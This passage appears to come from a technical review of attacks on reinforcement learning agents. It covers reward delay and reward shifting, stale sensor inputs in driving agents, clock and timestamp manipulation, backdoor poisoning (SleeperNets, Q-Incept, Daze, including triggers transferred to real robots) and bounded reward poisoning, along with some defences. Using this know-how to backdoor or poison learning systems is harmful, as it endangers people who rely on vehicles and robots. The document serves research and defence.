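In *Reward Delay Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Feng and colleagues (2022) studied an attacker who can delay an agent's rewards while it learns but can't change their size. In a driving agent, the reward often comes from a computation, such as working out from camera images how far the car is from the centre of its lane. The attacker delays the reward by taking control of the scheduler, which decides when each computation runs. Sarkar and colleagues consider this realistic because ROS 2, a common software framework for robots, has few security checks and lets users substitute a different scheduler. They also assume that the attacker can read the learner's memory but not write to it.

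Q-learning records each step as a transition (s, a, r, s′), consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The attacker stores the most recent rewards and chooses which one to release at each step. The learner then records the correct states and action, but with a reward earned by another action.

Suppose an agent has a good action that pays 1 and a bad one that pays 0, the discount factor γ is 0, and the agent chooses between them at random. Its estimate for each action is then the average reward it has recorded for that action. If rewards arrive on time, the estimates are 1 and 0. If each reward arrives one step late, the agent records the reward of the previous action instead:

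| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | good | good | bad | bad | good |
| Reward earned | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward recorded | – | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the long run, the estimate for action *a* approaches

P(previous action was good | current action is *a*).

If the agent chooses at random, its choices are independent, so the estimated reward is 0.5 for both actions and the agent can't tell them apart. If it tends to alternate, repeating its last action only 20% of the time, the estimates are 0.2 for the good action and 0.8 for the bad one, so a constant delay can teach the agent that the bad action is better.

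Sarkar and colleagues tested the attack on Pong and Breakout with Double DQN, a standard form of deep Q-learning. When rewards arrived up to eight steps late, agents scored close to −21 in Pong, the worst possible result, and close to 0 in Breakout. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning did hardly more damage than one that released stored rewards at random or one that delayed every reward by eight steps. Allowing delays of up to 16 steps added very little damage because the agents' scores were already close to the minimum.

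In Pong, an eight-step delay probably pushes many rewards past the end of the rally that produced them. The agent then receives its +1 or −1 after the ball has gone or a new rally has begun, when the screen looks much the same whoever won the point, apart from the score display. Q-learning passes values back from later states to earlier ones, so it has little basis for rating winning positions above losing ones.

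The attack also ruined agents that could already play. The two-action example suggests why. If an agent picks the good action 90% of the time, independently at each step, a one-step delay moves its reward estimates for both actions towards 0.9. The agent still earns a high reward, but its estimates no longer give it a reason to prefer the good action.

### Steering what the agent learns

Random delays are enough to stop an agent from learning, but not to teach it a specific behavior. In a second set of tests, the attacker tried to make the agent stay still in states where a normally trained agent would move. Random and fixed delays achieved this only by chance. The trained attacker succeeded much more often, and so did a simple rule that releases the highest stored reward when the agent's preferred action is the one the attacker wants, and the lowest otherwise.

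This attacker can only move rewards, not create them, but that can be enough to keep the agent choosing the wrong action. In the two-action example, suppose the agent has come to prefer the bad action. It still tries the good one occasionally and earns a 1. The attacker releases a 0 for the good action and holds the 1 until the agent next takes the bad action. The recorded average is then 0 for the good action and slightly above 0 for the bad one, so the agent keeps its mistaken preference.

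The trained attacker's reward is also delayed, because the agent's final performance can't be measured until training ends. Sarkar and colleagues therefore gave the attacker a substitute reward at every step. In the general attack, this reward is higher when the agent's updated preferences favour actions that had low values in its previous estimates.

### Checking the order of rewards

A learner could put a secure timestamp on each reward and reject any that arrive out of order. To test this defence, Sarkar and colleagues limited the attacker to delaying or dropping rewards without changing their order, which they call reward shifting. Agents still scored about −20 in Pong, and their Breakout scores also stayed far below normal. Random shifts were very harmful too, but the trained attacker now had a clear advantage over them.

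This is unsurprising, since delaying every reward by exactly eight steps also keeps them in order. The learner needs to know which action each reward belongs to, and it can't tell that from the order alone.

These results cover two games and one family of algorithms, whose updates use one reward at a time. Methods that add up rewards over many steps may be less fragile. In the two-action example, suppose the agent judges each action by the sum of the next ten rewards to arrive. With a one-step delay, that sum contains the previous action's reward, the current action's reward and eight later ones. It averages 5.5 after a good action and 4.5 after a bad one, so the agent still learns which is better. Sarkar and colleagues didn't test such a method.

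### Late observations and overcorrection

Once training is over, a late reward can't harm the agent, but a late observation can. Correct readings can make a machine unstable if they arrive too late. Suppose a car is 1 metre to the right of its lane's centre, and at each step it moves sideways by the full offset in its latest reading. If readings are *d* steps old, the offset *x* follows

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − xₜ₋d.

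The table shows the offset in metres, with negative numbers to the left of the centre. The car had been 1 metre to the right for some time before step 0.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One step late | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Two steps late | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

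With a one-step delay, the car swings from side to side forever. With a two-step delay, the swings grow until it leaves the road. Both happen because the car keeps correcting an error it has already corrected. Smaller corrections are safer. If the car moves by only 30% of the reading, it overshoots by about 26 centimetres with a two-step delay and then settles. But it takes longer to return to the centre when there is no delay.

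### Delaying one of a car's sensors

A driving agent usually combines several sensors, and an attacker may be able to delay just one of them. In *STA*, Shenghao Xiong and Xiaolin Chang test this with an attack called the Split Temporal Adversary. The victim agents drive through dense traffic in the CARLA simulator, using a front camera image and numeric data on the car's speed and planned route. At each step, the attacker decides whether to interfere and which input to replace with its value from ten steps earlier. The agent might then combine a current view of the road with an old speed.

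The attacker is a reinforcement learning agent rewarded only for collisions. Its inputs are the victim's observations, the action the victim would take without interference, and the number of attacks left. It doesn't need access to the victim's network. It can attack up to 30 steps in an episode of at most 50.

The table gives the percentage of episodes that ended in a collision. The ordinary attack alters the content of observations and learns when to attack, as the Split Temporal Adversary does. DARRL is designed to resist the worst perturbations of an agent's observations, but Xiong and Chang trained all their victim agents on clean observations.

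| Victim | No attack | Random delays, one sensor | Random delays, both sensors | Ordinary attack | Split Temporal Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 6.8 | 4.0 | 12.0 | 16.8 | 35.6 |
| SAC | 2.8 | 4.0 | 5.2 | 16.8 | 18.2 |
| DARRL | 2.8 | 4.4 | 6.8 | 32.2 | 18.6 |
| Vision-language policy | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 62 |

The vision-language policy is a driving agent built on a model that processes images and text. All of its results are multiples of 2%, which would fit about 50 episodes. On that assumption, its collisions rose from 1 to 31, far too large a change to be chance.

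The results also show that an agent's performance under an ordinary attack poorly predicts its performance under delays. The PPO and SAC victims crashed equally often under the ordinary attack, but well-chosen delays caused nearly twice as many crashes for PPO as for SAC. DARRL suffered much more from the ordinary attack than from delays. *STA* doesn't state how large the ordinary perturbations were, so the comparison doesn't show which kind of attack is stronger in general.

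Random delays to a single sensor did not appear to harm the PPO victim. Its collision rate was lower with the delays than without any attack, but the difference was about seven episodes in 250 and could easily be chance. So old readings alone don't explain the damage done by the trained attacker.

This method still used most of its budget of 30 attacks per episode, averaging 24 against PPO, compared with 29 for the ordinary attack. Xiong and Chang present the lower average as more efficient, but a collision ends the episode, so an attacker that causes more collisions has less time to use its budget. For example, an attacker would also average 24 if it used all 30 attacks in every episode without a collision and about 14 in the others.

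The trained attacker's advantage over random delays may come largely from delaying consecutive steps. If 30 of 50 steps are delayed at random, a run of old readings lasts only 2.5 steps on average. A trained attacker can keep the readings old for 20 or 30 steps in a row. The experiments don't test an attacker that delays one sensor for a single unbroken run without choosing when to start. If that attacker did nearly as much damage, the victim would be vulnerable to sustained delay, and an attacker would have less need to learn its timing.

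### Mismatched sensors and competing programs

A self-driving car that combines camera images with LiDAR scans, which measure distances with laser pulses, first has to match each image to a scan. It usually compares their timestamps and accepts a pair if they are close enough, for example within 0.1 seconds. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called DejaVu that exploits this. The attacker gives an old scan a newer timestamp, so the car pairs it with a current image.

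The attacker can do this by taking over a sensor's computer or impersonating the sensor on the car's network. It can also attack the clocks. In a test with four small computers, a malicious device claimed to have the most accurate clock, and the others followed it, as their protocol requires. The device then set the time back by 0.2 seconds every 0.22 seconds, so the system combined images and scans from different moments.

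DejaVu targets perception rather than a reinforcement learning agent, but its effects suggest what an agent using the same sensors would face. With one detection model, delaying the LiDAR by a single frame, about a tenth of a second, cut the score for detecting cars from 84.1 to 9.7 out of 100, while delaying the camera had almost no effect.

That drop may overstate the danger. The usual test on this dataset counts a car as found only if the predicted and true boxes share at least 70% of their combined volume. A car moving at 10 metres per second relative to the sensor travels 1 metre in a tenth of a second. If the car is 4 metres long, shifting its box 1 metre lengthways reduces the overlap to 60%, so the test counts it as missed. A driving agent might still avoid the car despite a 1-metre error in its estimated position, at least when there is room to spare.

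The harm can come from lateness or from a mismatch between sensors, depending on the task. Shahriar and colleagues also tested a model that tracks cars from frame to frame. Delaying both sensors by the same five frames lowered its accuracy by only 1.4%, whereas random delays of up to five frames lowered it by 60.5%, so most of the loss came from the mismatch and the scrambled frame order. For a second detection model, however, delaying both sensors by one frame was worse than delaying either alone. Its score for cars fell from 88.8 to 30.5 when only the LiDAR scan was late, and to 9.6 when the camera image was late as well.

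In a simulation of a complete self-driving system, old LiDAR scans caused the car to collide head-on with a truck it hadn't detected. In another case, the car braked for a vehicle that had already passed. Shahriar and colleagues showed that these failures can happen, but they didn't measure how often they occur or test the attack on a real car.

An attacker may not need access to the sensors or the clocks. Programs on the same computer share its hardware, so one that uses it heavily can slow the others. *Chronos* (Li, Wang and Zhang, 2021) introduced an attack that uses this interference. According to *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and vehicles, *Chronos* showed that a program without special privileges can make drones and autonomous vehicles lose control, without exploiting a software vulnerability.

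A longer delay isn't always worse for the victim. In *An Empirical Study of Performance Interference*, Li, Wang and colleagues found that slowing a program as much as possible often triggers a fail-safe, such as setting the speed to zero. Their tool, TimeTrap, searches for delays long enough to cause a dangerous movement but too short to trigger the fail-safe. They also found that most robot software can filter out an occasional late result, and that serious harm requires several late results in a row. This fits the weak effect of random delays on the driving agents, though the systems are different.

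### Late actions

If all of an agent's observations are equally late, it makes no difference whether the delay comes before or after its decision. *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) explains that what matters is the total time for the observation to arrive, the agent to choose and the action to take effect. The car in the lane example swings just as widely if its readings are current but its steering responds two steps late. This doesn't cover an attack that delays only one of several sensors, where the readings also contradict each other.

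Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, trained agents to cope with late actions in Lunar Lander. At each training step, an adversary chose a delay of 0 to 10 steps. A purely hostile adversary can make the task impossible, which teaches the agent nothing useful, so the researchers also rewarded the adversary for keeping the task solvable. They judged this by how well a second agent could do under the same delays.

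Agents trained this way did better than the alternatives, particularly with delays of 0 to 3 steps. Agents became overcautious when the adversary's only objective was to lower their reward, and fragile when its only objective was to keep the task solvable. But every method did badly once delays exceeded four steps, even though training had included delays of up to ten. The delay also stayed the same throughout each test episode, so the results don't show how the agents would handle an attacker who varies it during an episode.

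Delay did even more damage in a pilot test for *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), a benchmark for AI models that control robot arms. When commands took effect 400 milliseconds late, one model's success rate fell from 97% to 1%. No other fault in the pilot was as destructive. The benchmark still leaves delay out of its score because software around the model can fix the problem by waiting for the arm to stop before planning again. Leaving it out is reasonable for an arm in a scene where little else moves, but a car in traffic often can't stop and wait before planning its next move.

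*Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act through robots, points out that some simulators pause while the model is thinking. Their success rates measure whether the model makes good decisions, but not whether it makes them in time. The survey recommends keeping the simulated world moving and reporting how old the observation behind each action is. A test that pauses the simulation would miss both accidental and deliberate delays, which is better evidence that time is neglected than the small number of papers about delay attacks.

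An attacker could also delay the victim's actions by feeding it inputs that take its network longer to process. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) surveys such attacks but finds only one on robots or vehicles, a backdoor in a driving model, that meets its requirement of measuring or deliberately increasing the slowdown.

### Verifying when signals were produced

Sarkar and colleagues recommend hardware that guarantees synchrony, meaning that each reward reaches the learner with the state and action it belongs to. Reliable timestamps could achieve much the same if the learner used them to match rewards to transitions as well as to check their order. It could hold each transition until the reward with the matching timestamp arrives, then store the two together. Waiting eight steps would hardly matter to an agent that learns from a replay buffer of many thousands of old steps.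 If a reward were dropped, the learner could leave out that transition instead of learning something false from it.

This works only if the timestamps are right. Luo and Suh (2022), in *WIP*, describe an attack on robotic vehicles that protect their clocks and stored timestamps with secure hardware. The vehicle reads a sensor and then reads the clock. If the attacker interrupts it between these steps, the old reading gets a later timestamp, even though nobody has tampered with the clock or the stored value. The vehicle therefore needs to protect the two steps as a single operation.

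Software also has to use timestamps properly. Li and colleagues examined 241 timing problems in eight open-source robotics and driving projects. In 24% of them, the developers had left timing requirements out or assumed them. In 34% the requirements were incomplete, and in 42% they were complete but the system didn't enforce them. For example, one program that calculates a vehicle's position checks that its motion readings fall between two camera images, but doesn't detect whether any readings are missing.

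A defender can also check whether sensors contradict each other. Shahriar and colleagues trained a detector on normal driving data to recognise how closely camera images and LiDAR scans usually agree over three consecutive messages. They measured how often it rated an attacked sample as more suspicious than a normal one, where guessing would score 50%. The detector scored 97% on one dataset and 99% on another for constant clock attacks. It scored 92% and 88% for random ones, because irregular shifts are harder to distinguish from ordinary variations in timing. The attacker in these tests did not try to evade the detector.

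### Learning to act with delays

An agent can compensate for a known delay by recording the actions it has taken since the observation was made. In the lane example with readings two steps old, the agent corrects by 1 metre at step 0. At step 1 it still receives a reading of 1 metre, but it has recorded a correction made since that reading, so it does nothing and the car stays in the centre.

More generally, if the delay is always *h* steps, the last observed state and the *h* actions chosen since then contain everything the agent needs, so together they can serve as the state of an ordinary MDP. The difficulty is that the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with *h*. Lunar Lander has four actions, so a four-step delay gives 256 possible sequences for each observed state, and a ten-step delay gives more than a million.

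If delays vary up to a known maximum, the system can hold every early action back until that maximum has passed. An attacker who stays within the limit then gains nothing by varying the delay, because every action takes effect equally late. But the agent always responds as slowly as in the worst case. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (Wikman, Proutiere and Broman, 2025) criticises this approach as too conservative when most delays are short.

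In their alternative, the agent sends a table of actions instead of a single one. Each row is for a different possible delay, and when the table arrives, the machine uses the row that matches the actual delay. If a table based on an observation from step 17 arrives at step 20, the machine uses the third row. The first action in that row is for step 20, and the rest are for the following steps in case the next table is late. With random delays and delays recorded on a WiFi network, this method earned the highest average return on all but one of the simulated robot tasks.

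Delays chosen by an attacker might be harder to handle than those caused by a WiFi network. To prepare a table, the agent has to predict which of its earlier actions the machine will use in the meantime. Wikman and colleagues note that their prediction method works well when delays are similar from one step to the next. An attacker could alternate between short and long delays to make the prediction wrong. It could also delay a table beyond its last row, so that the machine discards it.

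Late observations can also arrive in the wrong order. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* (2025) explains that this is harmless if each observation shows the full state, because the agent can use the newest one. If each shows only part of the state, as a single camera image does, the agent also needs the older observations and has to put them in the right order. The paper's method does this by updating an estimate of the current state with whatever observations have arrived.

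Recent models for robot arms can tolerate long delays if they are trained for them. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) tested a model with random observation delays of up to 40 steps, twice the maximum in its training. The model still completed 64% to 78% of tasks, depending on the type. A rival method completed at most 6.4% of any type, compared with at least 93% of each type without delays.

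These delays were random, though. An attacker with the same 40-step limit could use the longest delay every time or save it for when the arm is about to grasp something. The Split Temporal Adversary would be a natural way to test such a model, since random delays also had little effect on the vision-language driving policy, but it crashed in 62% of episodes when an attacker chose the delays.

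## How can an attacker exploit the way an agent assigns credit?

An attacker who delays rewards can make an agent credit the wrong action. If the attacker can also change the size of the rewards, they can try to teach the agent a specific behavior, such as a backdoor. To plant a backdoor, the attacker adds a trigger, such as a small checkerboard pattern at the top of the screen, to a few of the agent's observations during training and rewards the agent for responding with a target action. Without the trigger, the trained agent should behave normally.

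In the simplest method, the attacker gives the agent a fixed reward in a triggered state: 1 for the target action and −1 for any other. This can fail because the agent also takes future rewards into account. Suppose the target action gives a reward of 1 and leads to a state worth 0, while another action gives −1 but leads to a state worth 5. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the target action is worth 1 and the other is worth −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5, so the agent learns to choose the other action.

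A larger bribe would work here. If the target action earns a reward of *c* and the other earns −*c*, any *c* above 2.25 is enough. But *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) gives two small examples in which raising the bribe doesn't help.

In the first, the target action pays *c* and ends the episode. The other action pays −*c* but keeps the agent alive, so it can collect more bribes later. If the trigger appears at every later step, the agent prefers to survive when

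−c + γc/(1 − γ) > c,

which is true for any γ above 2/3, however large *c* is. (Rathbun and colleagues give the threshold as 1/2 because their sum doesn't discount the first of the later bribes.) The trigger is usually much rarer than this. If it appears at a fraction β of later steps and the other steps pay nothing, the threshold rises to 2/(2 + β). An agent with γ = 0.99 would then have to meet the trigger in more than about 2% of steps before this problem arose.

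In the second example, two routes lead to the same final reward *F*, but one takes a step longer. The extra step delays the final reward, which makes the slow route worse by (1 − γ)F, but it also gives the agent another chance of a bribe, worth βc on average. Both amounts are discounted equally, so if βc is larger, the agent learns to take the slow route even without a trigger, and the victim may notice. A bribe large enough to work in triggered states can therefore spoil the agent's normal behaviour.

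### Cancelling the future

The remedy in *SleeperNets* is to subtract the discounted value of the next state from the reward in a triggered state. Let *b(a)* be 1 for the target action and 0 for any other. The false reward is then

r′ = b(a) − γV(s′),

where V(s′) is the value of the next state in the poisoned task under the agent's current policy. With this reward, the Bellman equation gives

Q(s, a) = r′ + γV(s′) = b(a) − γV(s′) + γV(s′) = b(a).

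The value of future states cancels out, so the target action is worth 1 and every other action is worth 0. In the example with a state worth 5, the action that leads there now has a reward of −4.5, and the 4.5 it gains later brings its total value to 0.

The triggered state is now worth at most 1, whatever it was worth before. If it used to be worth 7, the agent would learn to avoid places where it might meet the trigger. The attacker prevents this by raising the previous step's reward, here by 0.9 × (7 − 1) = 5.4. The return from that step is then the same as if the agent had never met the trigger.

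Rathbun and colleagues prove two theorems about this scheme. A policy is optimal in triggered states if and only if it always takes the target action there. A policy is optimal in normal states of the poisoned task if and only if it is optimal in the original task. The proofs assume that triggered observations never occur naturally, that each one corresponds to exactly one normal state, and that the attacker knows the values and can set rewards of any size. The theorems describe optimal policies, which a neural network may not find.

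Adding terms about the future to rewards can be harmless. Reward shaping, a standard way to speed up learning, adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for some function Φ of the state. This lowers the value of every action in state *s* by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action stays the best. *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2019) uses this fact to distinguish shaping from poisoning. *SleeperNets* changes how the actions rank because it removes the value of future rewards in triggered states and adds extra reward for only one action.

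### The advantage of hindsight

In practice, the attacker doesn't know V(s′). An attacker who has to choose a false reward as soon as the agent acts can only guess what will follow. The *SleeperNets* attacker waits until the episode is over and adds up the discounted rewards that followed to estimate this value. It then edits a small random sample of steps before the agent learns from them. The agent chose its actions without seeing any triggers, so the episode was normal.

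Rathbun and colleagues argue that this attack needs no more access than editing rewards one at a time, because either attacker must already have broken into the training computer. They tested it on agents trained with PPO in six environments, poisoning at most 0.5% of steps. The table shows how often the trigger produced the target action, as a percentage averaged over three training runs. TrojDRL and BadRL change rewards by fixed amounts. The last column shows the percentage of its normal return that the agent kept under *SleeperNets* without the trigger, capped at 100%.

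| Task | TrojDRL | BadRL | SleeperNets | Normal return kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway Merge (driving) | 57.2 | 0.2 | 100 | 99.0 |
| Safety Car (robot navigation) | 86.7 | 70.6 | 100 | 96.5 |
| Trade BTC (bitcoin trading) | 97.5 | 38.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Car Racing | 73.0 | 44.1 | 100 | 97.0 |
| Breakout | 99.8 | 99.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Q*bert | 98.4 | 47.2 | 100 | 100 |

BadRL normally optimises its trigger, but here all three attacks used the same hand-made one. TrojDRL also cut the agent's return in Car Racing to 27% of normal.

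The subtraction that cancels future rewards seems to matter in fewer tasks than the theory suggests. When Rathbun and colleagues left it out, the attack still succeeded every time in Breakout and Safety Car. With the larger of two bribes, it also succeeded every time in Q*bert and 99.9% of the time in bitcoin trading. The subtraction was clearly necessary only in Car Racing, where the attack succeeded about 23% of the time without it and 97% to 100% with it. In Highway Merge, the subtraction raised success from 84% to 99% with a bribe of 10, but a bribe of 30 worked without it. Some of the advantage over TrojDRL must therefore come from editing finished episodes and correcting the reward before the trigger, which the attack does with or without the subtraction.

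### Keeping rewards within their natural range

An attacker needs a large false reward to cancel out high expected future rewards. Many training programs clip rewards to a narrow range, and a simple check can flag any reward the task could not produce. In Q*bert, where rewards lie between 0 and 1, *SleeperNets* and TrojDRL produced rewards as low as −5 and as high as 6.

Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2025), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, show why a limit on rewards can defeat these attacks. In their example, the target action ends the episode with no reward, while another action leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. With γ = 0.9, that state is worth 10, or 9 when discounted back one step, so cancelling it requires a reward of −9. If rewards have to stay between 0 and 1, the most the attacker can do is give 1 for the target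 action and 0 for the other, which leaves the target action worth 1 and the other worth 9. Forcing the agent to try the target action more often, as some versions of TrojDRL do, doesn't help the attacker, because it doesn't change what the action leads to.

The Q-Incept attack falsifies the record of what the agent did. In some steps where the agent did well, the attacker adds the trigger and replaces the recorded action with the target action. The agent then credits the target action with a result that another action produced. In the example, the target action appears to give a reward of 1 and lead to the valuable state, for a total of 10 compared with 9. Of the attacks described here, this one targets credit assignment most directly, because the good result and its reward can both be genuine.

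The next table shows success rates when all attacks had to keep rewards within the range the attacker had observed. CAGE-2 is a simulation of defending a computer network.

| Task | Steps poisoned | TrojDRL | SleeperNets | Q-Incept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | 0.3% | 22.5 | 55.6 | 100 |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 4.4 | 0 | 100 |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 13.5 | 11.3 | 100 |
| Breakout | 0.1% | 99.3 | 100 | 100 |
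| CAGE-2 | 1% | 5.6 | 0.1 | 93.2 |
| Highway Merge | 10% | 1.2 | 1.5 | 61.6 |
| Safety Car | 0.1% | 54.0 | 87.0 | 100 |

The limit on rewards greatly affected *SleeperNets* in Highway Merge and Frogger but had no effect in Breakout, where a single wrong move seldom matters. More poisoning didn't always help. In Frogger, *SleeperNets* succeeded 46% of the time when it poisoned 0.1% of steps, but never when it poisoned 0.3%. In CAGE-2, Q-Incept's success rate stayed below 5% when Rathbun and colleagues left the recorded actions unchanged, so the false credit was essential there. A defender could presumably detect the altered actions by comparing them with an independent log of what the agent did.

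### An attack without access to rewards

In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) consider a developer who releases a simulator with a hidden backdoor. Many victims compute rewards outside the simulator, so the developer can neither see nor change those rewards. The attack, Daze, instead changes the consequences of the agent's actions. In a triggered state, the agent continues normally if it takes the target action, but otherwise loses control for a few steps while the simulator carries out random actions, which usually earn little.

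The rewards are correct for what happened in the simulator, and the agent correctly learns that ignoring the trigger leads to a series of bad steps. Daze therefore works better against an agent that is good at assigning credit. An agent that considered only immediate rewards would account for only the first bad step. Rathbun and colleagues prove that, if acting at random is never optimal, every optimal policy in the altered simulator takes the target action when triggered and is also optimal in the original task.

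On three simulated MuJoCo robots, Daze succeeded 92% to 99% of the time, while *SleeperNets* stayed below 8% and TrojDRL reached 20% to 66%. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the two older attacks were designed for agents with a fixed list of actions and Rathbun and colleagues had to adapt them. On four Atari games, where the older attacks worked as intended and had no limit on rewards, Daze succeeded at least 97% of the time and *SleeperNets* succeeded every time.

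Rathbun and colleagues also moved poisoned agents from the simulator to two real robots. The trigger made the first robot accelerate at a crossing and hit another robot, and the second turn sharply, crash and drop the ball it was carrying. They believe these are the first reinforcement learning backdoors to work on real robots.

### Small changes that add up

An attacker may also want to change an agent's behaviour in normal states, without a trigger. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) studied this for Q-learning in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*. Their attacker wants the agent to learn a particular policy and can change the reward at each step by at most Δ.

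Changes at successive steps add up through the Bellman equation. If the attacker changes every reward by Δ, the return changes by at most

Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + … = Δ/(1 − γ).

An attacker who can change the reward at each step by at most Δ can shift an action's value by at most Δ/(1 − γ), which is ten times Δ when γ = 0.9. The attacker can lower the value of the best action and raise the value of another, so it can't reverse their order unless 2Δ/(1 − γ) is at least as large as the gap between them. Zhang and colleagues use this to prove that an agent is safe below a certain Δ.

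In the corridor from the start of this report, walking forward from Room 1 is worth 7.29 and the side door is worth 5, so this formula guarantees safety for Δ below about 0.11. The true threshold is higher because the corridor has only four steps. The attacker can lower all four forward rewards by Δ, which lowers the value of walking forward by 3.44Δ, and raise the side door's reward by Δ. The agent switches once Δ exceeds about 0.52. An attacker who could change only the final reward would have to cut it by more than 3.14, so spreading the changes over the whole route makes each one much smaller.

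### Following the learner's progress

A fixed attack changes the reward for a given step in the same way throughout training. An adaptive attack also depends on the agent's current value estimates. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, an agent moves along a line of five states towards a goal at the right-hand end. The attacker wants it to walk into the wall whenever it is in the leftmost state.

With a fixed attack, the agent may have to reach a target state by chance many times before it learns what the attacker wants to teach it there. The adaptive attacker reads the agent's table of action values and first rewards the agent for moving towards that state. If there are several target states, the attacker starts with the one furthest from the starting point and makes sure that later lessons don't undo earlier ones.

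Zhang and colleagues prove that this can take time polynomial in the number of states if Δ is large enough and the attacker cares about only a few states. Their upper bound on the time for the fixed attack is exponential. In tests on lines of 3 to 12 states, where both kinds of attacker had the same large Δ, the time grew roughly exponentially for the fixed attack and linearly for the adaptive one.

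On the five-state line, the adaptive attack needed about 30 steps and the fixed one about 9,430. But the adaptive attacker could change each reward by up to 1, while the fixed attacker could change it by only 0.2, so the comparison exaggerates the advantage of adapting. When both were limited to 0.1, the best adaptive attacks did no better than the best fixed ones. Adapting to the learner's progress seems to help mainly when the attacker can make large changes.

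Planning such an attack is a hard learning problem. In four tests, attackers that Zhang and colleagues trained from scratch by reinforcement learning never taught the agent every target action, probably because they seldom explored the right states. Training worked much better when it started from the hand-designed adaptive attack. On one 10 × 10 grid, this cut the time needed from about 1,000 steps to 500.

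### Tasks that resist poisoning

In some tasks, an attack can fail because disobeying the attacker leads to better opportunities later. *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an example with two states and two steps. The attacker wants the agent always to stay where it is. Staying earns 0.25 in the first state and 0.6 in the second. The attacker can make the reward for moving 0, the lowest value allowed, but doesn't change the reward for staying. The agent earns 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 if it obeys from the start, but 0 + 0.6 = 0.6 if it moves first and then stays, so the attack fails by 0.1.

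*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) sets out exactly when this kind of attack can succeed in a linear MDP, where the rewards and the probabilities of reaching each next state are weighted sums of features describing each action in each state. Under the paper's definition, an attack succeeds if the agent follows the target policy in almost every episode and the total change to its rewards grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so that the average change per episode shrinks towards zero.

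The attacker can achieve this by leaving the rewards for target actions alone and lowering the rewards for other actions. As the agent learns, it tries the other actions less often, so the attacker has to intervene less often. To determine whether the attack is possible, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues calculate ε*, the largest margin by which permitted changes can make the target action better than every alternative in all the states that the target policy visits. They prove that the attack is possible if and only if ε* is above 0. In the example with two states, the attack falls short by 0.1, so ε* is −0.1.

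Shared features can also protect an agent. Suppose each feature of another action is twice that of the target action, and the target action's reward is 0.4. An agent that knows rewards are linear in the features will infer that the other action's reward is 0.8. The attacker can show a lower reward each time the agent tries that action, but the rewards from the target action continue to imply 0.8, so the attacker has to keep intervening.

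Most realistic tasks aren't linear, so Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues trained networks to find approximately linear descriptions of three control tasks (Half-Cheetah, Mountain Car and Pendulum). For each task, they collected 100 descriptions that their calculation classed as vulnerable and 100 that it classed as robust. The attack succeeded in 97% to 100% of the vulnerable cases and failed in 88% to 93% of the robust ones.

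Resistance to poisoning depends partly on how the agent represents the task, because the same task could be vulnerable under one learned description and robust under another. The researchers point out that this resistance may not carry over to the original task. An agent that resists one target policy may also still be vulnerable to another, and an attacker who only wants the agent to perform badly may have many target policies to choose from.

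### Methods that spread credit over several steps

Some methods pass a false reward back to earlier steps faster than one-step Q-learning does. An n-step return includes the next *n* rewards in each estimate. Eligibility traces record recent states or actions and use each new error to update all of them. PPO usually estimates advantages in a similar way, weighting an error *k* steps later by (γλ)ᵏ, where λ is a setting between 0 and 1.

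With the common settings γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, a false reward changes the estimated advantage of the action ten steps earlier by 54% of the reward's size. The changes to all affected actions add up to about 17 times the false reward. In principle, an attacker could use these weights to choose when to insert a false reward so that the agent assigns blame to particular earlier actions.

Nobody seems to have published an attack aimed at n-step returns, eligibility traces or advantage estimation. The closest work attacks agents that use such methods, but doesn't target the estimates. *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (2020) poisons agents trained with PPO and three related algorithms. In *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the attacker invents a false reward function and relies on the agent to learn it,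 whichever algorithm the agent uses. This gap in the research may not be important, since attackers already succeed without knowing how the agent calculates credit.

### Choosing which steps to poison in a dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded steps. An attacker who has the whole dataset can compare all the steps before deciding which to change. *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Qiu, Zhao and Li, 2025) gives the attacker one total budget for changes to the dataset and allocates more of it to the steps expected to influence learning most.

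They measure influence by the temporal-difference error δ, which is the bracket in the Q-learning update. If εᵢ is the size of the change to step *i*, they maximise

Σ |δᵢ| εᵢ, subject to Σ εᵢ² ≤ C.

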